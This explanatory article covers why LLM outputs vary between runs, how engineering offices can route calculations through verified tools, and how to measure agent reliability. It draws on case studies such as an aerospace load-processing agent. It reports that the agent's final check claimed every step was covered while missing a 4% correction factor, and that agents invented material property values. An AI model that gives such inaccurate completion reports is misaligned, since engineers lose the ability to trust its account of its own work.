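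Such a small difference matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. If "simply" scores 5 and "fixed" scores 3, rounding will not reverse their order. Rounding could reverse scores of 5.02 and 5.01, because LLM servers commonly use number formats that keep only two or three significant digits. Near ties are also more likely to occur in a long answer. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of departing from an earlier run, only about 37% of answers 1,000 tokens long would match that run word for word. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, a guide for users of its Azure cloud service, warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable.

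To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and later differences produced the other versions. The company then replaced the usual calculation routines, called kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

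The experiment isolates the cause convincingly, but it used one model and one open-ended question, so finding 80 versions is weak evidence of how much engineering calculations would vary. Both birthplaces are also correct. Differences between runs did affect results in a study by Atıl and others, cited by Zhao and colleagues. Repeated runs of hosted models, on settings meant to be deterministic, left a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible scores on a task.

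### What identical outputs cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work. Running a smaller model on one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers in the normal way. Its first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 61.5% longer than normal. Within weeks, developers cut the average slowdown to 34.35% in SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

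Later measurements on large models suggest a larger slowdown. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM, another open-source program of this kind, and found that its batch-invariant mode cut output per second by up to 74%. In one test with realistic traffic, the normal mode finished in 37 seconds and the batch-invariant mode in 124. The slowdown depends on the model and the workload, so an office should measure it on its own tasks.

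For a commercial provider, the larger problem is that one customer's request for identical outputs slows down everyone else in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which required a deterministic answer. Because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

Researchers are working on faster methods. The LLM-42 system generates text with the fast kernels, checks it at intervals with a deterministic calculation, and goes back if the results differ. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model generates the answers. Zhao and colleagues report that CoRun produces 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Their check for identical outputs covered 32 prompts on each of three models, with at most eight output tokens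 per prompt, so it provides little evidence about long answers. CoRun suits busy servers but becomes inefficient when only one request is running.

An engineering office rarely has that kind of load. If it runs its own model, it can accept the slower mode for the few calculations that need it. A simpler option is to send requests one at a time to a server nobody else is using, with stored prompts switched off, so that the batch size stays at one.

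Both open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, now include deterministic modes. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still described its mode as a beta in November 2026. Users switch it on with one setting, and the developers have tested it on versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, among others. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that also works at temperatures above zero, with a default seed of 42. An engineer who wants several drafts can use a different seed for each and still reproduce them all. SGLang also includes a repeat test, which should report a single unique answer.

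CoRun's guarantee does not cover different hardware, kernel versions or number formats, or a different number of GPUs sharing the model. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that another GPU or software version may return different values. The office therefore has to keep the server configuration fixed along with the model, much as it would keep an old version of an analysis program to reopen an old job.

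### What commercial providers offer

Customers of the large AI companies have less control, and in some respects less than they had three years ago. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that identified its server configuration. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promised "mostly" deterministic outputs if the seed, the fingerprint and all other settings matched. The company has since deprecated both features (it advises against using them and may remove them), and its API reference warns that determinism is not guaranteed.

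Some developers are also removing the temperature setting. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature or top_p. Anthropic has removed the same settings from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, for customers who use the model through OpenRouter, says that requests may still contain the settings but that they "will be ignored". An older script with temperature set to zero will therefore run without an error, and its author may wrongly believe that the setting took effect.

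Some older models still accept the settings. Anthropic's *Release notes* from November 2026 mention requests that change the temperature of Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic warns on its *Method* page for programmers that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. Microsoft describes the seed on Azure as best effort only. Engineers who use commercial models should therefore expect some variation and plan their checks for it.

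### Causes outside the model's arithmetic

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's "chat-latest" always points to a recent ChatGPT model, which the company replaced in June, August, October and November 2026. More specific names are safer, but the models behind them can still change. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images. It kept the same names and recommended that customers with image inputs rerun their evaluations. An office that used either model to read dimensions from scanned drawings could have got different numbers before and after that date.

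Retrieval, where an assistant searches documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, is another source of variation. If someone adds the second generation of Eurocode 3 to the office library, a question about sideways buckling may return clause 8.3.2 instead of 6.3.2. The same model then receives different text for the same question. Web searches are less predictable still, because pages and rankings change without notice.

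An agent's output can also depend on timing. Suppose an agent waits up to 60 seconds for a finite element result. In the morning the result arrives in 40 seconds, but in the afternoon the job has to wait for a software licence, so the agent times out and uses a hand formula instead. Two tools that run at the same time may also return their results in a different order between runs. Since October 2026, OpenAI's service for building agents has by default condensed earlier parts of a long conversation in the background while the agent works, so when the summary replaces the full text could also vary.

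The wording of a request affects the answer, and users often do not see the whole request. The model also receives the application's own instructions, earlier messages and sometimes the date, so two engineers who type the same question may send different prompts.

### Isolating the cause

The engineer with the sagging beam can find out why the outputs vary by changing one thing while holding everything else fixed. She first decides which differences matter, in this case differences in the sag to the nearest 0.1 mm and in the assumed supports, but not in the phrasing. She then saves one complete run, including the model's name and settings, every instruction, the retrieved passages and the tool results. If the application hides some of these, she can test only the parts she can see.

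1. Send the saved input repeatedly, with searches and tools switched off and their recorded results included as text. If the answers differ, the cause lies in the model or its server. If they agree, go to step 4.
2. Set the temperature to zero, if the model accepts it. If the variation stops, it came from sampling.
3. If it continues, use a private server and process one request at a time, or switch on a batch-invariant mode. If the answers now agree, batching was the cause. On a commercial service this step is usually impossible, and the engineer can conclude only that the cause is on the provider's side.
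4. Let the search run live but keep the recorded tool results. Compare the retrieved passages as well as the answers.
5. Restore the recorded passages and let the tools run live. Log when each result arrives and whether any tool failed.
6. Restore all the recorded material and change only the wording of the question.

She can detect a model update by sending the same saved input again some weeks later and comparing the two sets of answers. For the other tests, she should alternate between the original and the changed setting. If she ran one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, any difference in the answers might come from the load on the server rather than the setting.

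The number of runs also matters because rare faults are easy to miss. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, twenty runs will miss it 36% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The engineer can use repeated runs to estimate Pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts all succeed, but a diagnosis needs only enough runs to tell two settings apart. Causes can combine. A changed passage may bring the probabilities of two tokens so close that rounding determines which one is chosen. If no single change explains the variation, the engineer has to vary two things at once.

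*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, 2026) suggests that the token probabilities from a single run may show how likely the answer is to vary, because another run could choose a different token where the top probabilities are nearly equal. This would avoid many repeat runs, but the user needs access to the probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not provide.

In the beam example, step 1 would show variation and step 2 would probably stop it. But the variation is a sign that the prompt lacks information, and a lower temperature would only hide this. It is better to state in the prompt that the beam is simply supported. If those words widen the gap between the two scores from 2 to 12, the chance of "fixed" falls from about 12% to about six in a million, even at temperature 1.

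### Matching the control to the cause

| Cause | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Temperature zero or a fixed seed | Many new models accept neither |
| Batch size | Batch-invariant mode or a private server with one request at a time | New hardware or software can change the result |
| Model updates | A dated model version or a stored copy of an open-weight model | Providers withdraw dated versions |
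| Retrieval | A fixed copy of the document library | The copy goes out of date |
| Tool timing | A rule that the agent stops if a tool fails, and a fixed order for results | The tool itself may change |
| Wording | A template with blanks for the project's values | New values can still lead to a different method |

Pinning, which means fixing the exact version of every component, works well for a project of a few months but is less useful for a bridge that someone will reassess in thirty years. OpenAI's dated version of GPT-5 from August 2025 has a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, sixteen months later. The company's API reference lists a dated version of GPT-5.5 but no dated version of any GPT-6 model. A firm can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but it also has to keep hardware and software that can run it.

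Caching avoids the problem of model versions by storing the answer. When someone sends exactly the same request again, the software returns the stored answer without calling the model. Providers also sell prompt caching, which stores the processed input to save money, but the model still generates a new answer each time. Storing answers makes a tool look repeatable without making the model more reliable, so an office should switch off this kind of caching when it tests the tool.

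Replay extends the idea to a whole agent run. The software records every reply from the model and every tool result, then feeds them back in the original order. A programmer can use this to find out why a run went wrong, or to test a new version of the surrounding code without any variation from the model. Because the model's replies are recorded, replay cannot show what the model would do now.

For calculations, the most durable control is usually to save the script that the model wrote and rerun it, as the engineer in the earlier example did with her script for combining loads on two hundred beams. Sampling, batches and model updates could change the result if she asked the assistant for a new script every week, but they cannot affect a tested script that she saves with its input file and the versions of the programming language and libraries. She needs the model again only when the method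 changes.

### Finite element, flow and crash solvers vary too

Engineers have dealt with rounding differences in their own software for decades. A parallel finite element program divides the structure among several processors, and elements on both sides of a dividing line contribute to the forces at shared points. Changing the number of processors can change the order in which the program adds these contributions. Some programs give different results between runs on the same machine, because they add each contribution as it arrives.

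Rounding has a tiny effect on an ordinary static analysis. Double-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying this by the condition number of the equations, a measure of how strongly they magnify small errors, gives a rough estimate of the difference in the results. With a condition number of 10⁸, the relative difference would be around 10⁻⁸, or a ten-millionth of a millimetre on a sag of 10 mm. Many large models use iterative solvers, which stop once the remaining imbalance falls below a set limit. In these models, that limit, perhaps one part in a million, usually matters more than rounding.

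Flow and crash simulations can magnify the difference much more. In a simulation that follows turbulent eddies through time, two runs that differ in the last digit will eventually show completely different eddies. Engineers therefore compare averages, such as the mean drag over many seconds, and set the tolerance from how much that average still fluctuates. In a crash simulation, a thin steel rail may fold left or right almost equally easily, and a rounding difference can determine the direction, which changes the loads on the parts behind it.

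Solver developers, like developers of LLM servers, must choose between speed and repeatability. For example, the crash simulation program LS-DYNA has an option that makes it add forces in a consistent order when several processors share one memory, but this slows the run somewhat. Many engineers leave such options off for routine work and set a tolerance on the quantity that matters to the design.

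An engineer can set that tolerance by running the unchanged model several times with different numbers of processors. Suppose the footwell of a car may be pushed in by no more than 150 mm, and five runs give 118, 119, 120, 121 and 131 mm. A tolerance of about 15 mm would cover this scatter, and even the worst run is 19 mm below the limit. A 1 mm tolerance would reject a model that is working as well as it can. If some runs had exceeded 150 mm, the engineer would do better to change the rail so that it always folds the same way. Fixing the order of addition would only hide the problem, because the sheet thickness of real cars varies far more than the last digit of a calculation.

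The office can also apply a numerical tolerance to part of an LLM's output, such as the sag, but the support conditions and clause number have to match exactly. It should compare these separately from the sag, because a wrong assumption can produce a number that happens to fall within the tolerance. Surrogate models are closer to conventional solvers. A different batch size may change the last digits of a predicted stress, but a surrogate that returns a single number doesn't generate further tokens that could amplify the difference.

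### When a fixed answer is wrong

A fixed seed can make a model repeat an unlikely wrong answer. If the seed in the beam example produces the random number 0.9, the model will choose "fixed" on every run at temperature 1, although it would choose "simply" in almost nine out of ten draws without a fixed seed. The engineer will then see 2 mm every time, with no disagreement between answers to warn her of the mistake. Temperature zero avoids this problem, but it will still repeat the mistake if "fixed" has the highest score. A saved script that contains an error will also repeat it on every run.

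Determinism also applies only to exactly the same input. A spreadsheet gives the same result whether an engineer types the span as 6 or 6.0, but to an LLM these are different tokens. "A beam between two columns" may make an LLM more likely to assume rigid ends than "a beam on two supports", even if both engineers mean the same beam. With every setting fixed, the first wording could give a deflection of 2 mm every time and the second 10 mm. An office should therefore try several seeds and several reasonable wordings before it freezes a configuration, and investigate any disagreement then, because freezing can hide it.

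## Leaving the calculation to verified tools

An office that cannot make an LLM give the same output every time for the same request can still restrict what the model does. The model reads the request, chooses the method and the order of the steps, and writes up the answer. A fixed, tested version of ordinary engineering software produces every number. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe this as separating interpretation from computation, and Bekele (2026) describes the same division in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*

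*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes a system in which LLM agents choose the method, write the solver code and interpret the result. Only the Runner, a component without an LLM, executes the code and extracts the probability that the structure fails. The reported probability therefore comes from a real calculation, but that calculation can still be wrong because an LLM has just written the code. A verified tool removes this weakness because someone has already tested its formulas.

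### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the office has turned its formula for the sag of a beam into a tool, and the engineer asks how much her 6 m beam will sag. The application has already given the model a description of each available tool, with the inputs it needs and their units. The model picks the beam tool and writes a short structured text, instead of an ordinary answer, with the tool's name and the inputs: a span of 6 m, a load of 10 kN/m, a stiffness of 210 GPa, a second moment of area of 8,000 cm⁴ and simple supports. The application reads this text and passes the inputs to the tool, before which the model has calculated nothing.

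The tool validates the inputs before it computes anything. If the span is missing or the support type is not on its list, it returns an error message, and the model can correct the call or ask the engineer. The tool also checks dimensions, so it rejects a load of "10 kN" where it needs a force per metre. It then converts the units, evaluates 5wL⁴/384EI and returns 10.0 mm with the inputs, the intermediate values and its version number. The application adds this output to the model's context, and the model writes its reply.

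These checks catch inputs of the wrong kind but not wrong values. A mistaken load of 100 kN/m would pass them, and so would fixed ends for a beam that rests on simple supports.

Material data should come from tools too. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give the example of Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy, at 400 °C. A model that answers from memory may give a yield strength of about 880 MPa, the room-temperature value, while a query to a materials database returns 620 MPa.

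### Foundations designed from method cards

Bekele (2026), in *GeoMCP*, applies this division of labour to soil and foundation calculations at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The paper warns that an LLM asked for one author's formula may silently use a factor from another's and still produce a plausible number. GeoMCP therefore stores each method in a "method card", a readable text file that lists the variables and their units, the equations, the assumptions, the limits of use and the published sources. The card for Terzaghi's theory of bearing capacity contains the equation

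q_ult = c′N_c + qN_q + ½γBN_γ

where q_ult is the pressure at which the ground under a long strip foundation fails, c′ the cohesion of the soil, q the pressure of the soil beside the foundation at the level of its base, γ the weight of the soil per cubic metre and B the foundation's width. The three N factors depend on the soil's friction angle. An engineer can compare the card with the book without reading any program code.

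The engine that evaluates the cards contains no soil mechanics. It reads the equations, checks that both sides of each have compatible units, and allows only approved mathematical functions. It can also iterate, for instance when the required width depends on a pressure that itself depends on the width. AI assistants reach the cards through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Written procedures called skills require the assistant to classify the problem and consider drainage and groundwater before it calculates.

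Bekele tested the system on a Eurocode 7 worked example from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The task was to find the width of a 21.4 m-long strip foundation under six columns of a four-storey concrete building. Eurocode 7 has three design approaches, which apply safety factors to loads, soil strength and resistance in different combinations.

| Design approach | Published width | GeoMCP's width |
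|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 m | 1.497 m |
| 2 | 1.21 m | 1.211 m |
| 3 | 1.74 m | 1.738 m |

At the published widths, GeoMCP's values for ground resistance were within 0.012% of the official ones. This is good evidence for the engine and the one card involved, but weaker evidence for the assistant, because the answer to this single problem was already known. The worked example also gives two conflicting groundwater depths, 1.5 m in its text and 2.5 m in its figure, and only the figure's value reproduces the published results. On a real project, engineers would have no published width with which to check which depth was right.

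Somebody also has to verify every card. The Terzaghi card printed in the paper cites his 1943 book but sets N_c to 5.14 for a soil without friction, which is Prandtl's value. Terzaghi's is 5.7. The error is about 10% and on the safe side, but the engine would repeat it on every run. The worked example could not have exposed the error because it used a different card. An engineer with the book can find it in a minute, which is the main advantage of the format.

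GeoMCP accepts numbers with or without units, but those without get less protection. The Terzaghi card expects the friction angle in radians. If a model sent 32 without a unit, meaning degrees, and nothing checked the range, the formula for N_q would give 27.6 instead of 23.2. That value looks normal, but it is 19% too high, which is an error on the unsafe side. An office that builds such tools should make units compulsory.

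### Processing engine loads at GKN Aerospace

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tried the approach on a realistic industrial task at GKN Aerospace. They published the work as a preprint in March 2026 and, with a wider test, in a journal in July. The component was a turbine rear structure, which sits behind the low-pressure turbine of a jet engine and passes loads between neighbouring parts. GKN checks its strength under loads supplied by the engine manufacturer. The manufacturer had sent new loads because a neighbouring part had changed, but the component's shape and finite element mesh stayed the same. The agent had to turn 100 load cases into input files for the finite element program, following a written company procedure and using a verified load-processing tool.

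The new delivery departed from the previous one in four ways.

| Change | Effect on a script written for the old delivery |
|---|---|
| File in YAML format instead of JSON | The script cannot read the file |
| Imperial units instead of SI | The forces may be wrong without any warning |
| Attachment points named left and right instead of port and starboard | The finite element run fails later |
| All forces in one direction (Fx) need a factor of 1.04 | These forces are about 4% too low without any warning |

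The factor corrected a mistake in the manufacturer's export. Instead of issuing a new file, the manufacturer told GKN to apply the correction itself. Leaving out the factor is the harder of the two silent errors to notice. A kilopound is about 4,448 newtons, so a mix-up of units would probably produce absurd stresses, but a force that is 4% too low looks plausible.

Two GKN engineers did the task with Claude Code, an agent that works with files and programs on the engineer's computer. Engineer 1, who was familiar with such agents, asked for a plan. The agent read the task sheet, the procedure and the previous analysis, and proposed seven steps that dealt with all four changes. The engineer answered "yes", and the agent wrote an 85-line script, ran it and reduced the 100 load cases to the six critical ones. It warned that the new loads exceeded the old ones, in one case by about 30%. Engineer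 1 then spent six minutes checking the script and the files.

Engineer 2 had not worked with agents before and asked for one small step at a time, running the scripts and looking at each result before going on. At one point the agent used a load tool function that did not exist, and discovered the mistake when it checked the manual. After a reminder from the researcher, the engineer had the agent compare the work with the company procedure. The agent found and corrected three departures, including a bearing that should not have been in the output. The engineer asked for a final check, and the agent reported that the work covered every step. The engineer remembered the factor of 1.04 only after that report.

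Both engineers ended up with the same load files, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues treat this as a sign that the approach suits different styles of supervision. The transcripts in the preprint also suggest a weakness. In the second session, the agent's final check missed the 4% error, and a person caught it from memory. The factor was in the task sheet but not in the procedure, so checking against the procedure could not have revealed the error. An engineer who asks an agent for a final check should name every document that contains a requirement.

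The team also ran the agent ten times without an engineer. In the journal version, the agent also built and solved the finite element model in these runs, with a simulated connection to the company's computing server. All ten runs passed, although an agent with a failure rate of about one in four could still pass ten times. In another ten runs, the team instructed the agent to stop if the inputs did not match the procedure. Each time, it stopped before calling the load tool and listed the four discrepancies.

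The two versions use different reference answers. The preprint took Engineer 1's output as correct after a company expert had checked it independently, so a mistake that both had missed would have counted as a pass. In the journal version, the expert defined the correct result and read the logs of all the runs. The perfect score also came after the team had fixed wrong tool descriptions and contradictory documents, and had moved to larger models when smaller ones made mistakes.

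The test involved two engineers and one scenario, which is not enough to show how the agent would handle a fifth change or another company's work. It covered one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a task with a fixed sequence of steps. The team did not compare the agent with a conventional script or with engineers working alone. It also did not test conflicting procedures, which it expects would make the agent perform worse. The lead author is a permanent employee of GKN, which partly funded the research.

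The agent also did not leave the whole calculation to the verified tool. The load tool could not read the new file format or apply the correction, so the agent wrote code to rename the attachment points and multiply the forces by 1.04 before it called the tool. This multiplication is an engineering calculation, and the script that performed it was a few minutes old. Engineer 1 still needed the six minutes of checking, but the verified tool reduced what there was to check.

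### Errors a correct tool cannot catch

A verified tool can calculate the wrong thing. Bekele gives the example of a model that misjudges whether water can drain from the soil under load. In clay, drainage determines which strength and formula apply, but the engine evaluates either formula without flagging the error. Many limits on a method card are plain sentences that only a reader can apply, such as a note that the method suits centrally loaded foundations. But an office can turn some of them into checks. For example, a tool that requires the eccentricity of the load as an input can reject a load that is off centre.

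Misread inputs may be the most common problem, and two studies have measured them. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an engineering drawing into a finite element model. All the scripts it generated in tests ran to completion, but it scored only 0.60 out of 1 for reading supports and other boundary conditions from the drawings, and about 0.65 for reading which points the members connect. Newer models probably read drawings better, but a completed run still doesn't show that the supports are in the right place.

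Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026), in *PDE-Agents*, first verified their heat-flow solver against exact solutions, then asked agents to simulate three invented materials. Without access to a database of the materials' properties, the agents made values up and scored 0.34 out of 1 for using the right ones. With the best method of supplying the database, they scored 1.00. The test is artificial, but a public model has just as little information about a company's own alloy. The system also applies nine rules before each run to flag problems such as a negative conductivity or missing boundary conditions. These rules catch impossible inputs, but not a realistic value used for the wrong material, such as the conductivity of copper (about 385 W/mK) in a model of a steel part, where it should be about 50.

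An agent can also pick the wrong load case. The GKN working folder contained both the old and the new loads, and the tool would have processed either. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in a medical example, in which an agent bases its decision on the wrong document or reads "or" in a procedure as "and". If a procedure requires an uplift check when a roof is light or the site is exposed, an agent that makes the second mistake will skip the check for a light roof in a sheltered valley. Xu and colleagues reduce these errors by giving each step only the data it needs and leaving the branching to code.

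The last opportunity for error comes after the calculation, when the model writes the report. The tool may return 10.0 mm and the model may write 1.0 mm, or attach the right number to the wrong beam. These errors are the easiest to prevent, because the application can copy the numbers from the tool's output into the results table and leave the model to write only the surrounding text. The engineer still has to read that text, because a statement such as "the beam passes" can also misreport a result.

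A clean calculation record can make all of these errors harder to see. Bekele warns that a polished report with citations and complete mathematics may discourage critical review. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues noticed this effect in themselves. They were more tempted to accept an output once a second agent had approved it, and they read the conclusion before examining the steps. They suggest planting deliberate errors in the agent's output, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to keep baggage screeners alert, but they have not tested the idea.

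### Flexible agents and fixed scripts

If the model causes most of the remaining errors, an office might prefer to remove it and run a fixed script. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues argue that relying on such scripts is how engineering automation became so brittle. A script is written for particular file formats, names and methods, which keep changing over a product development programme that can last a decade. Companies respond by adding rules, which makes the script harder to understand, or by relying on the few experts who can repair it. An agent can read the new file and adapt. In the team's view, this flexibility and the agent's occasional errors have the same origin, so a company cannot have one without the other. It should therefore judge an agent by how well it performs the task, not by whether it takes the same path each time.

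The argument is convincing for the correction factor, which no existing script could have accounted for because it came in a separate notice. It is less convincing for the units, because the delivery stated them and a well-written script could have converted them or stopped. Some of what the study calls brittleness is a lack of input checks, which an office can add without an LLM.

For stable tasks, the evidence favours code. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, recorded an agent's successful runs on everyday digital tasks and had another agent turn them into fixed workflows. Most steps became ordinary code. A model made decisions only where the workflow required them, and could choose only from a given list. The workflows solved every new example of the same tasks and cost 1/98 as much as the agent.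 In Xu and colleagues' tests on 11 professional procedures, compiled workflows gave consistent results over repeated runs 56 percentage points more often than agents following the written text. The translation into a workflow needs its own check, because the system did 16 points worse without one.

These were not engineering calculations. A workflow recovers its cost sooner when the task recurs more often. García-Carrasco and colleagues recovered the cost of building theirs after 31 to 50 runs, but a company that receives four load deliveries a year would need almost eight years to reach 31. An engineer's time probably matters more than these computing costs, because every new script an agent writes needs to be reviewed.

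An office can change its choice between agents and fixed workflows over time. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes moving proven work in stages from agents to fixed workflows that use no LLM. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the code once, the code has to pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks, and no model controls the later runs. For GKN's task, an office could sensibly use a script that checks the file format, units and names of each delivery and stops at anything unfamiliar. An agent could then investigate and propose a change, which an engineer would review and test before the script ran again.

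The factor of 1.04 should stay out of the permanent script because it corrects a mistake in one delivery. If the manufacturer fixed its export and the factor remained in the code, the script would overstate every Fx force in later deliveries by 4%, and repeated runs would give the same wrong values. The engineer should enter such a correction as an input for that delivery, with a reference to the manufacturer's notice.

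## Measuring reliability with repeated trials

The GKN agent's ten passes out of ten are limited evidence of its reliability. Before an office relies on such a tool, it has to decide which tasks to test, what counts as a pass and how many runs to do.

### Building the test set

The usual way to test a program, comparing its output with a stored answer, does not work for an agent that words its reports differently each time or reaches the same sag through different steps. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues therefore define a test case as a complete situation: the instructions to the model, the engineer's request, the available tools and documents, the acceptance criteria, and the method of judging whether the output meets them. They expect a company to build up hundreds of cases, with experts writing and maintaining the expected results.

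Suppose the office wants to test an agent that uses its verified beam tool. Some of its cases might look like this.

| Case | Needed to pass | Fails the run, whatever else is right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m beam, 10 kN/m, simple supports | Sag of 10.0 mm, within 0.1 mm, from the beam tool | A changed input |
| The same load given as 685 pounds per foot | The same sag | A load with the wrong unit |
| No supports stated | A question to the engineer | Any value for the sag |
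| The beam tool does not respond | A report of the fault | A sag from memory or a hand formula |
| Two documents with different loads | A list of both values | A silent choice between them |

Most cases should come from finished projects, in roughly the same mix as the office's usual work. The rest should cover rare or awkward situations. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest three ways to make awkward cases out of ordinary ones: make a tool time out or return an error, rename or reorder the fields in a data file, and reword the request without changing its meaning. They then divide the success rate on the altered cases by the normal rate. If an agent passes 90% of the ordinary cases and 72% of the reworded ones, the ratio is 0.8, so the way engineers word their requests affects how often the agent succeeds.

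A test with a single request and answer may not resemble real use. One of the GKN engineers worked through the task in small steps, with each request depending on the previous reply. InfoQ's *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, a podcast with Zhou Yu, recommends testing conversational agents with simulated users who have different personalities and goals. An office could start more simply, with a few scripted conversations in which the engineer corrects an input halfway through.

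If the tool's job is to find mistakes, the test set also needs calculations without any. The same problem arises in crack inspection at NASA, where Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, point out that an inspector who reports a flaw everywhere will find 100% of the flaws. Specimens without flaws are needed to measure how often an inspector raises false alarms.

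The office should fix the acceptance criteria before the first run. Otherwise someone will accept a sag of 10.4 mm as close enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum results in advance, and reporting each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Separate reporting matters most for severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety measure out of the overall average because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a good average. If the beam agent silently chooses between two loads, that should count as a failure even if the rest of the report is excellent.

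Automatic scoring makes large tests practical. If the agent writes the sag, supports and tool version to a file with fixed fields, a short script can compare them with the criteria. The first GKN engineer spent six minutes checking one run. At that rate, checking 200 cases with ten runs each would take 200 hours.

### Pass@k and Pass^k

Two measures with similar names summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a tool succeeds at a task with probability p in each run, then

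Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and Pass^k = pᵏ

In practice nobody knows p, so testers estimate both measures from n trials with c successes. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, use these estimators:

Pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formulas count the possible groups of k trials that contain at least one success, or only successes.

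Hamdi and colleagues give the example of three successes in five trials. There are ten ways to choose three of the five trials. Every group of three contains a success, because only two trials failed, so the estimate of Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of Pass^3 is 10%. The same formulas give the other rows of the table.

| Successes in 5 trials | Single-run success | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
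|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |

With so few trials, the estimates for a single task are rough. If the true success rate were 60%, Pass@3 would be 93.6% and Pass^3 would be 21.6%. The estimators are correct on average, so they are more useful when averaged over a whole test set than when used to judge a single task.

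Pass@k suits work in which the office can easily and reliably recognise a correct attempt. If an agent proposes three beam sizes and a verified design program checks each one, two bad proposals waste only a little computing time. Without such a check, a high Pass@k is of little use, because the engineer has three answers and does not know which is right. Pass^k suits work in which every output goes into use, such as processing each new delivery of engine loads. The single-run rate suits a result that an engineer requests once and then checks, since it shows how often the check will find something wrong. The choice of measure can change how reliable a tool appears. In the finite element coding tests by Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 with a simple set of tools scored 96.5% on Pass@3 but 77.1% on Pass^3.

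Pass^k also distinguishes between two kinds of unreliable tool with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always solves three of four cases and always fails the fourth, while another solves each of the four cases 75% of the time. Both succeed in 75% of runs, but Pass^3 is 75% for the first and 42% for the second. The office can avoid giving the first agent the type of task it fails, but the second may fail on any task.

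Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate. The result is 1 for a tool that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An office should therefore never quote this measure without the success rate.

### How much a run of passes proves

An engineer can work out from a run of straight passes which success rates are still plausible. A tool that succeeds with probability p passes k independent runs in a row with probability pᵏ. At a success rate of 50%, five straight passes have a probability of about 3%, so after seeing them an engineer can reasonably rule out 50%. At 60% the probability is 8%, which is unlikely but not unlikely enough to rule out. By the usual convention, the engineer rules out every success rate that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. The lowest rate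 left satisfies pᵏ = 0.05, which gives

p = 0.05^(1/k)

This value is the 95% lower confidence bound, a special case of the Clopper–Pearson method. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) derives the method for any number of failures.

| Straight passes | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The confidence level describes the test, not the tool. If the office requires 29 passes out of 29, a tool whose true reliability is 90% or less will pass the test at most 5% of the time. The reliability and confidence percentages are easy to swap. The summary of Collins's report says that 29 trials without a failure support 95% reliability with 90% confidence, but they support 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Supporting the summary's claim would take 45 trials without a failure.

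Pradas-Gómez and colleagues recommend repeating each case three times during development and at least ten times before deployment, with more repetitions for critical or more autonomous agents. Three passes support a success rate of only 37%, so three repetitions are for exposing gross faults. Ten passes may be enough if an engineer reviews every output, as the team intends, but not if nobody checks the output.

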